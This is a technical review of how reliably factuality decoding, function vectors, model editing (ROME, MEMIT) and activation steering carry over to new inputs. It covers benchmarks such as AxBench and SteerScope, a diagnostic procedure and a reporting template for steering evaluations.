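DoLa is meant to make answers more factual by favouring tokens whose probability rises between an earlier layer and the last one. Of ten models tested on TruthfulQA, only the original Llama 7B and Pythia 6.9B chose the correct answer more often with DoLa. Five did not change and three got worse, including Qwen 2 72B, which fell from 44 to 39 per cent.

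Part of the original success came from a scoring error. In Llama 7B, DoLa had reportedly raised the share of probability on correct answers from 0.41 to 0.64, but the calculation treated raw scores as log-probabilities. Correcting the error lowered 0.64 to 0.52, which removed about half of the gain.

DoLa assumes that factual knowledge emerges gradually from layer to layer. Da Silva and colleagues found that the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers tended to rise at the same layer, which would make a comparison with earlier layers uninformative. This fits DoLa's failures, but the researchers did not change the layer at which the answers emerged to see whether DoLa would then work.

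The other two methods are meant to replace the examples in a prompt with a vector. Given a few pairs such as France and Paris, a model usually names the capital of the next country. A function vector is the sum of the average outputs of selected attention heads on such prompts, and researchers add it to the activations for a prompt without examples. A task vector is a whole activation recorded from a prompt with examples, and researchers substitute it for the corresponding activation in a prompt without them.

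Da Silva and colleagues tested these methods on 11 word tasks in up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. The table shows how many combinations of model and task reached a given share of the accuracy the model achieved with five examples in the prompt.

| Method | At least 50% | At least 75% | At least 90% | At least 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
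| Function vector, full search | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vector | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

The full search tried eight strengths, from 0.5 to 64, and eight numbers of attention heads, from 2 to 1,024, at every layer. It raised the share of combinations reaching 90 per cent from 20 to 52 per cent, so some of the method's apparent failures were due to its default settings. These results are optimistic, because they use the best setting for each combination and each test had only 50 word pairs.

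One failure came from assuming that a few attention heads carry the task. In Mistral v0.3 7B, the function vector for naming capitals did not work until it included 128 heads, about a tenth of the total, and it kept improving up to 512. Because the researchers varied the number of heads directly, this is causal evidence for that model and task.

The differences between models remain mostly unexplained. The researchers found no pattern linking the failures to the number of layers, vocabulary size or most other architectural features. They suspected that a second stage of pretraining might explain DoLa's failures, but in OLMo, the one model whose checkpoints they could examine, answers emerged in the late layers long before that stage began. Instruction tuning and similar post-training improved function vectors on average but made task vectors worse. DoLa, function vectors and task vectors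 are different methods from Contrastive Activation Addition, so their failure rates do not carry over to it, although the need to retune for each model probably does.

### How an edit can miss its own subject

ROME computes an edit's key from the subject's name after random lead-in texts, which *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) gives as only 2 to 10 tokens long. If the same subject produces a different key $k$ in another context, the formula for the edit implies that the output changes by

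$$\hat{W}k - Wk = \beta\,(v_* - Wk_*), \qquad \beta = \frac{k^{\top}C^{-1}k_*}{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_*}$$

The number $\beta$ is the share of the edit that the new context receives. It is 1 for the original key, and when it is 0.3 the output moves only 30 per cent as far as intended.

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Keys to Robust Edits*, measured this kind of similarity in Llama 2 7B, on a scale where the original key scored 1. When they rephrased the subject, for example from "Slovenia" to "Republic of Slovenia", the similarity generally fell below 0.4, sometimes to the level of a random key. When they put 512 tokens of unrelated Wikipedia text before the prompt, the similarity ranged from 0.2 to 0.9.

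The success rate of ROME's edits also fell, from 100 per cent on the original prompts to 61 per cent with rephrased subjects and 90 per cent after long contexts. The smaller drop after long contexts suggests that an edit can still work when the key changes considerably. It only needs to keep enough of its intended effect to make the new answer more likely than the old one.

To test the explanation more directly, Yan and colleagues trained a small adapter to bring the keys of rephrased subjects closer to the key used for the edit, without showing it the new fact. With ROME, success on rephrasings used in training rose from 61 to 88 per cent, and on new rephrasings from 63 to 76 per cent. This is close to causal evidence, because changing the suspected cause restored much of the lost control. The smaller gain on new rephrasings may mean that the adapter had partly memorised the training ones.

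An experiment in *Everything is Editable* (2024) is further evidence that the subject's representation plays a role. Editing at the last token of the question instead of the last token of the subject reduced ROME's accuracy from 77.9 to 44.1 per cent on the original questions and from 68.4 to 23.6 per cent on paraphrases.

Making an edit respond to a wider range of keys risks changing statements about other subjects, because different subjects can have similar keys. Yan and colleagues found that the key for Michael Jordan was close to one from a passage about Kobe Bryant, so an edit meant for one player could affect statements about the other.

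Keys do not explain every failure. In Park and colleagues' experiments, edits failed more often after contexts related to the old answer than after arbitrary ones. When the context came from the user, MEMIT's edits succeeded 73.9 per cent of the time after sentences with words linked to the old answer, 85.2 per cent when random words replaced the linked ones, and 87.4 per cent after random contexts. Some of the extra loss may arise in later layers, where attention to a word such as "iPhone" can bring back "Apple" even if the edited layer produced the right value.

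In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the lead-in texts from their method, CoRE, were enough on their own to raise success after words linked to the old answer from MEMIT's 72.7 per cent to 80.1 per cent. Adding CoRE's penalty on differences between internal states raised it to 83.1 per cent. Building the edit from too narrow a set of contexts was therefore one cause of the failures. However, the new lead-in texts affect both the key and the value, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

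### A procedure for finding the cause

The following order of checks is a synthesis of these findings, not a published protocol, and is untested as a whole. Each check requires the new inputs, so an evaluator should set some aside for a final test of any repair.

1. Measure the unsteered model on the new data. If it fails easy questions in the new format, the problem is its ability to understand the input. If it already shows the behaviour almost every time, steering has little left to add. If it behaves very differently from before, weaker transfer is less surprising, given the modest correlation that Tan and colleagues found.
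2. Swap the answer positions. If the effect stays with the letter, the vector probably represents the letter and not the behaviour. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes how this can arise when a model's mistakes all involve the same answer, because the contrast between right and wrong examples is then also a contrast between labels.
3. Sweep the strength, recording the relative strength and the fluency of the text. If control returns when the relative strength matches its old value, the dose was too small. If the text breaks down before control returns, the direction is a more likely cause. If control keeps falling as the strength rises, the vector points the wrong way for these inputs.
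4. Rebuild the vector from the new data using the same method, and rescale it to the old vector's length. If the new vector works, the old direction does not suit the new data. If it also fails, the behaviour may not have a single direction there, or the examples may not elicit it. Low agreement and separation would favour the first of these explanations.
5. Change the metric. If control appears in the choice of letter but not in free text, the original score measured something narrower than the behaviour. A metric can also be too strict. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, 10 to 35 per cent of failed prompts looked the same internally as successful ones, and the correct token ranked between second and fifth.

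The metric comes last because the other checks are comparable only if they use the same score.

In Braun's experiments, a vector built from about 150 examples had nearly the same direction as one built from 500 for most datasets, with a cosine similarity above 0.95. A vector rebuilt from far fewer examples may differ from the old one by chance.

The evaluator should compare the two vectors by their effects, because their cosine similarity can be misleading. Vectors built from different types of prompt for the same behaviour had cosine similarities as low as 0.07 but performed about equally well. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) found that adding a perpendicular component to a vector mostly had little effect on the outputs, even after a change of topic or genre. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) tested 4,032 transfers of function vectors between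 prompt templates and found almost no correlation between cosine similarity and success (−0.20 to 0.13).

For an edited fact, the corresponding checks are to ask the unedited model the same question, restore the subject's original name, compare the keys, repeat the edit using contexts like the new ones, and then score free text. If restoring the name brings back the edited answer, the key is the likely problem. If the keys are similar but the model returns the old answer, the problem is more likely in later layers.

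In an invented example, a team has a vector that makes a model admit uncertainty, built from general-knowledge questions with two answer options. The vector raises the average logit difference from −0.5 to 1.1 on those questions, a gain of 1.6, but only from −0.6 to −0.2 on medical questions that include a patient's notes, a gain of 0.4.

The unsteered scores are similar, so the model has room to change, and it correctly answers simple questions about the notes, so it can read the new inputs. Swapping the answers gives gains of 0.5 and 0.3, so the letter explains little. The vector has length 8, and the average activation has length 40 on the old questions and 80 on the new ones, so the relative strength at strength 1 has fallen from 20 to 10 per cent. If the effect were proportional to relative strength and nothing else had changed, the gain would be 0.8, twice what the team observed.

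Doubling the strength restores the original relative strength but raises the gain to only 0.8, half the original. At strength 3, the text becomes repetitive. The team then builds a vector from 200 medical questions, rescales it to length 8 and applies it at strength 2, which gives a gain of 1.5. The lower relative strength and the unsuitable direction each cut the effect by about half, which together explains the fall to a quarter.

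So far the team has scored only which answer letter the model chooses. When the model writes freely, it admits uncertainty in 20 of 100 medical replies without steering and in 24 with the rebuilt vector, a difference that could easily be chance. With the original vector on the old general-knowledge questions, again in free text, the count rises only from 22 to 25. The original vector had never shown clear control over free text, even on familiar questions, so the new domain cannot explain the lack of control over free-text medical replies.

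## Combining the measurements and comparing methods

An evaluation of one intervention can easily produce a dozen scores, some better than before and some worse. To help decide whether to use the intervention, evaluators can average the scores into one number, require each score to pass a threshold, or plot control against side effects at each intervention strength.

How the scores are combined can determine which method ranks first. Suppose a judge rates replies from 0 to 2 for concept, relevance to the instruction, and fluency. One intervention scores (2, 1, 1) and another scores (1, 2, 2). The average used in most steering benchmarks ranks the second higher, but a rule that the concept score must reach 2 accepts only the first. Plotting the scores separately keeps both in the comparison, because each scores higher than the other on at least one measure.

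### The harmonic mean

That average is the harmonic mean, which Yang and colleagues used in their tests across languages. For these two interventions, it gives:

$$\frac{3}{1/2+1/1+1/1}=1.2 \qquad\qquad \frac{3}{1/1+1/2+1/2}=1.5$$

The intervention with half the concept score ranks higher. This ranking is right or wrong depending on whether the user can tolerate clumsy, off-topic replies.

Benchmarks use the harmonic mean instead of the ordinary mean because a single very low score lowers it much more. For example, gibberish full of the right words might score 2, 2 and 0 on three measures, which gives an ordinary mean of 1.33 but a harmonic mean of 0.

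The result also depends on whether the harmonic mean is taken before or after averaging over replies. Suppose half the replies score (2, 2, 0) and half score (0, 2, 2). Every reply has a harmonic mean of 0, so the average over replies is 0. Averaging each score first gives (1, 2, 1), whose harmonic mean is 1.2. The second method gives a moderate score even though no reply was both fluent and about the concept. Researchers should therefore combine the scores for each reply before averaging, and state that they did so.

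When the judge gives only whole numbers, a reply's harmonic mean can only be 0, 1, 1.2, 1.5 or 2. An average of 0.9 could mean that 90 per cent of replies scored 1 on everything and the rest had a mean of 0, or that 45 per cent scored 2 on everything and the rest had a mean of 0. Reporting the share of zeros distinguishes these cases.

### Averages, gates and curves

A single average is useful for choosing automatically among many settings. In Qwen2.5-7B, for example, Xu and colleagues found that the harmonic mean peaked at moderate strengths, because relevance and fluency fell as the concept score rose. An average is less suitable for approving an intervention, because a gain in one score can offset a loss in another at a rate that perhaps nobody chose deliberately.

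Pass-or-fail gates, such as Raj's capability budgets or the three gates in FaithSteer-BENCH, suit deployment decisions where some losses are unacceptable whatever the gain. They work poorly for comparing methods because they treat a narrow failure the same as a severe one. Pass rates also depend on how thoroughly the researchers searched over steering strengths. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* reports a pass rate of 0.38 for a 32-billion-parameter model, but warns against comparing it with the rates for smaller models, which had a finer search.

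A curve of control against side effects is useful for comparing methods when it is not yet known how much damage the eventual user will accept. Sometimes the curve alone is enough to rank two methods. In *RealControlBench*, Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to shorten the written reasoning of Llama-3.1-8B. A prompt cut its length by 29.6 per cent and left accuracy at 47.2 per cent. The steering method that shortened it most cut it by 22.8 per cent and left accuracy at 33.8 per cent. The prompt dominates that method, meaning that it is better on both counts, so it ranks higher however the two are weighted.

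If neither option dominates, the answer depends on the price of damage. Say a vector raises the concept score by 1.3 and causes side effects of 0.12, while a prompt raises it by 1.0 and causes 0.02. If one unit of side effects costs as much as $w$ points of concept score, the vector is better when

$$1.3-0.12w > 1.0-0.02w$$

which means when $w$ is below 3. Publishing this break-even price lets readers apply their own.

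### AxBench

In January 2025, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared activation steering with prompting and fine-tuning on 500 concepts, far more than earlier tests had used. The concepts were descriptions of sparse autoencoder features in Gemma 2. The test ran as follows:

1. For each concept, GPT-4o mini wrote 72 replies that expressed it, and the model to be steered wrote 72 ordinary replies. Each method used some or all of these.
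2. The steered model answered ten general instructions at 14 strengths, writing up to 128 tokens each time.
3. A judge scored concept, relevance and fluency from 0 to 2, and the researchers took the harmonic mean.
4. Five of the instructions determined the best strength for that concept, and the other five gave the reported score.

For the prompt baseline, a language model wrote a prompt about the concept, and the researchers placed it before each instruction. The table shows results for one of the two layers tested in each model, and the average over all four combinations of model and layer.

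| Method | Gemma-2-2B, layer 10 | Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.70 | 1.08 | 0.89 |
| LoReFT (fine-tuned changes to activations) | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| LoRA | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Trained vector (ReFT-r1) | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Mean difference | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| Linear probe | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.10 |

Prompting had the highest average, and its lead was much larger in the 9B model. Tuning can't explain this lead, since the vectors' strength was chosen from 14 options for every concept, while prompting had one attempt.

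AxBench also shows that a vector can detect a concept well but be ineffective for steering a model towards it. The mean-difference vector ranked a text with the concept above one without it about 94 per cent of the time, the best result of any method, but its steering score was only 0.24. Choosing sparse autoencoder features by how well they detected the concept made steering slightly worse.

The sparse autoencoders were at a disadvantage because a language model had labelled their features automatically. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, relabelled features with the tags people put on their posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. On several of the sites, the features then scored close to AxBench's figure for LoRA. The comparison is not like for like, because they also screened the features for their effect on the output and used different concepts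 from those behind the LoRA figure. But the screening made only a modest difference, which suggests that bad labels explain much of the original result. Prompting also improved with the simpler labels and still scored higher.

### SteerScope

By 2026, some newer methods had overtaken prompting on the AxBench score. SteerScope, from Yang and colleagues, tests whether they keep that lead when the evaluation covers more kinds of damage. It scores its 23 methods on 15 metrics in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. One measures how clearly the concept appears, and eleven measure side effects:

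- relevance and fluency
- accuracy on MMLU, SuperGLUE (language understanding), MATH (mathematics) and TruthfulQA
- success on IFEval, a set of instructions whose fulfilment a program can check
- two measures of social bias
- compliance with harmful requests and refusal of harmless ones

The remaining three cover transfer to other languages and dependence on the amount and choice of training examples.

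The composite side effect is the average loss across the eleven metrics:

$$D=\frac{1}{11}\sum_{j=1}^{11}\frac{M_j^{\text{before}}-M_j^{\text{after}}}{s_j}$$

Here $M_j$ is the score on metric $j$, reversed where necessary so that higher is better, and $s_j$ is the width of its scale. A composite of 0.10 means an average loss of ten percentage points. The composite can be small even when the loss on one metric is severe. If accuracy on MATH fell from 60 to 5 per cent and nothing else changed, the composite would be 0.05, the same as if every metric had lost five points.

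These are the gains and losses on English prompts in Gemma-2-9B, for 50 concepts. A language model wrote the tailored prompt for each concept. The blunt prompt is an instruction to include the concept even if the answer makes no sense.

| Method | Concept gain | Relevance loss | Fluency loss | Gain in harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-PSR | 1.41 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.18 |
| Tailored prompt | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 1.03 |
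| Blunt prompt | 1.45 | 0.51 | −0.03 | 0.98 |
| HyperSteer | 1.25 | 0.44 | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| Mean difference | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.35 |

A-PSR beat both prompts on the harmonic mean. In the main experiment, its concept gains were 1.20 in the smaller model and 1.30 in the larger one, with composite side effects of 0.11 and 0.12. This is consistent with the finding that no activation method beat the tailored prompt on concept without more side effects.

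Neither A-PSR nor the prompt dominated the other. Someone who needs the concept to be unmistakable may reasonably accept A-PSR's extra damage, although the blunt prompt shows that wording alone can also strengthen the concept while reducing relevance.

A-PSR's lead also depended on having many training examples. In a separate test with 24 examples per concept instead of 144, A-PSR raised the harmonic mean by 0.91 in the larger model, while the tailored prompt raised it by 1.06. In the smaller model, the gains were 0.63 and 0.79, respectively.

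### Changing the weights

Giving eleven metrics equal weight is arbitrary, so Yang and colleagues recalculated the composite with a million random sets of weights. They then counted how often the tailored prompt remained undominated, meaning no other setting had both a higher concept score and a lower composite.

| Weights | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly equal | 100.00% | 100.00% |
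| Any combination equally likely | 99.83% | 99.92% |
| Concentrated on a few metrics | 88.61% | 92.07% |

The result therefore did not come from equal weighting. Users who care about only one or two kinds of damage have more reason to check the results for those kinds, because the methods' rankings differed from metric to metric.

The test is easier to pass than it appears from the percentages. The setting with the highest concept score is undominated under every set of weights, however much damage it does, because no other setting scores higher on concept. If the prompt remains undominated, it is a defensible choice, but several other settings could be defensible too. Reweighting also cannot account for abilities that the eleven metrics don't measure.

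### What activation steering still offers

The clearest advantage of activation steering is a strength that the user can adjust. *DIAL* (2026) describes a small network, added to a frozen model, that learns to make an instruction count for more or less than usual. If $p$ is the probability of a token without the instruction and $q$ its probability with it, the network aims for a probability proportional to

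$$p^{\,1-\alpha}\,q^{\,\alpha}$$

Suppose there are two possible tokens and the instruction raises the probability of the first from 0.2 to 0.8. The target probability for that token is 0.5 at $\alpha$ = 0.5, 0.8 at $\alpha$ = 1 and about 0.98 at $\alpha$ = 2.

On 100 concepts absent from training, the concept score in Gemma-2-9B rose smoothly from 0.20 to 1.42 as $\alpha$ went from 0.5 to 2. Asking for a numerical level in the prompt gave coarser control. The overall AxBench score was 1.04 with DIAL alone, 1.06 with a prompt alone and 1.22 with both, so the two seem to work best together. Results on IFEval were similar. DIAL alone satisfied at most 53.8 per cent of the prompts, compared with 72.8 per cent for ordinary prompting and 76.9 per cent for the combination at $\alpha$ = 1. These scores leave out most of the side effects in SteerScope, so the combination still needs to be tested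 for them.

Another use is adjusting a behavior that an operator may want to increase or decrease. *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering* (2026) uses a mean-difference vector to make an agent call tools such as web search more or less often. The vector also worked for tools absent from its training examples, and had little effect on which tool the agent picked.

### Agents, long conversations and larger models

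RealControlBench tests steering on tasks that require more than a good first reply. In one part, a model has to call a tool, ask for missing information, or explain that no available tool can do the job. If it correctly asks or declines, the user supplies what was missing, and the model then has to make the right tool call.

Qwen3-8B made the right first decision 42.0 per cent of the time with a vector based on principal components, slightly more often than the 40.5 per cent with prompting. But it completed the follow-up only 16.3 per cent of the time with the vector, compared with 24.5 per cent with prompting. Anyone who evaluated only the first turn would therefore have chosen the wrong method.

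Cai and colleagues also ran 600 longer conversations in which the agent's tool calls had real effects on a simulated system. The best steering method beat prompting in all three models, with 63 successes against 57 in Qwen, 42 against 28 in Llama and 7 against 6 in Gemma. The margins in Qwen and Gemma are small, and picking the best of at least five steering methods after seeing the results favours steering, so only the Llama result looks like much of an advantage.

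Steering also appeared to beat prompting when models were asked whether an agent's next command was safe. One steering method reached 51.1 per cent accuracy in Gemma, against 48.9 per cent for prompting. Both are close to the 50 per cent expected from random guessing, so neither is usable.

For simple formatting rules, such as writing in lower case, prompting succeeded 90 to 96 per cent of the time, while the best steering method in each model succeeded 28 to 39 per cent of the time. No steering method ever got a model to end its reply with a required sentence.

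Steering might work better than prompting in long conversations, because a steering vector acts on every new token while an instruction at the start gets further away. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* tested this over 20 turns in Qwen3-8B, measuring the share of replies that scored at least 1 for both concept and fluency. That share fell from 91 to 71 per cent with a system prompt and from 93 to 80 per cent with the paper's own method. With Contrastive Activation Addition, it started at 36 per cent and fell to 10 as the model got stuck repeating itself. Steering can therefore stay effective for longer than a prompt, but common methods may fail much sooner, and the test covered only five concepts.

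*Model vs. User* (2026) reports a less clear-cut pattern for steering towards human values. In one set of conversations with Llama-3.1-8B, the effect of one prompting method had reversed by turn 7, another prompting method kept its effect throughout, and Contrastive Activation Addition fell in between. Averages over a conversation can hide these changes. In another condition, the prompt prevailed on average over a user pushing in the opposite direction, but its effect weakened sharply between the first and last turns in two of three models, including a 70-billion-parameter Llama.

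Evaluators also need a measure of repetition between replies, since replies that look fine individually may repeat each other. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* counts the sentences in each reply that closely resemble one from an earlier turn. This count tends to rise as any conversation gets longer, so the paper also reports it for the unsteered model.

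Evidence on model size is mixed. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* found a positive steering effect in all five models it tested between 24 and 72 billion parameters, with confidence intervals above zero. *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) compared two sizes of the open model OLMo in 16 combinations of dataset and method, using a harmonic mean of success, coherence and diversity. The 7B model did significantly better in eight combinations and the 32B model in two. Steering still works in larger models, but a method that balances success, coherence and diversity well in a small model may not do so equally well in a large one.

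### Limits that the benchmarks share

AxBench and SteerScope agree about prompting partly because both test the same two sizes of Gemma 2, a model from 2024, and take their concepts from the same list of automatic labels. Wu and colleagues say these labels often describe particular words and miss more abstract ideas. DIAL's main comparison uses the same 9B model and concepts from the same source. Agreement among the three is weaker evidence than agreement among three studies with different models and concepts would be.

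Much of the side-effect testing reuses familiar question sets, which models may have seen in training. Five of SteerScope's eleven side-effect metrics come from the probabilities of fixed answer options, so nearly half of the composite score may miss damage that builds up as the model writes.

Most of the prompts are also single requests. Cai and colleagues found that only one of the seven earlier steering benchmarks they list followed an agent over several turns. More generally, as *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* points out, a test can reveal a side effect only if it gives that behaviour a chance to occur.

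Finally, SteerScope relies on GPT-4o mini to score concept, relevance and fluency, and to choose each method's strength. A method can therefore score higher by matching that judge's biases. The harmonic mean magnifies some of the judge's mistakes, because one wrong zero makes the reply's overall score zero. Jørgensen and Hansen found that the AxBench judge had given a concept score of 0 to several replies on exactly the right topic. *DIAL* takes the median of three judges' scores for some of its results, which reduces the influence of a mistake by only one judge.

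### A reporting template

The template below describes a hypothetical vector that makes an assistant ask for missing details before acting. A team built the vector from travel requests and wants to use it for banking.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Target | Ask when a request lacks a necessary detail, and only then |
| Model | Open 9B chat model, with exact version and prompt template |
| Intervention | Mean-difference vector from 300 pairs of English travel requests |
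| Frozen settings | Layer 20, strength 1.5, every generated token; best of 20 settings on 200 other travel requests |
| Shift | Topic only: banking instead of travel |
| Baselines | No steering; best of 20 prompts on the same 200 requests; 20 random vectors of equal disruption, whose largest gain on travel requests was 7 points |
| Scoring | LLM judge; matched the agreed labels of two blind raters on 94% of 100 steered and 95% of 100 unsteered replies |
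| Test size | 400 incomplete requests per topic; 200 complete banking requests; 1,000 GSM8K problems; 300 harmful requests with one fixed jailbreak and one attempt each |
| Rule set in advance | Use the vector only if it beats the prompt on banking requests and the GSM8K interval excludes a loss of 3 points or more |

Changes are in percentage points, with 95 per cent intervals in brackets.

| Measure | No steering | Change with prompt | Change with vector |
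|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for the missing detail, travel | 30% | +32 (26 to 38) | +28 (22 to 34) |
| Asks for the missing detail, banking | 28% | +32 (26 to 38) | +14 (9 to 19) |
| Asks needlessly, banking | 5% | +4 (0 to 8) | +11 (6 to 16) |
| GSM8K accuracy | 78% | −0.4 (−1.8 to 1.0) | −2.5 (−4.5 to −0.5) |
| Complies with jailbroken harmful requests | 12% | +1 (−2 to 4) | +5 (2 to 8) |

The vector retained 50 per cent of its gain (29 to 71) when moved from travel to banking, and the prompt retained 100 per cent (75 to 125).

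The prompt is the better choice because the vector trailed it by 18 points (12 to 24) on banking requests, and the GSM8K interval includes losses of more than 3 points.

**Not tested:** conversations of more than one turn, real tool calls, languages other than English, long documents, and attackers who adapt to the vector.
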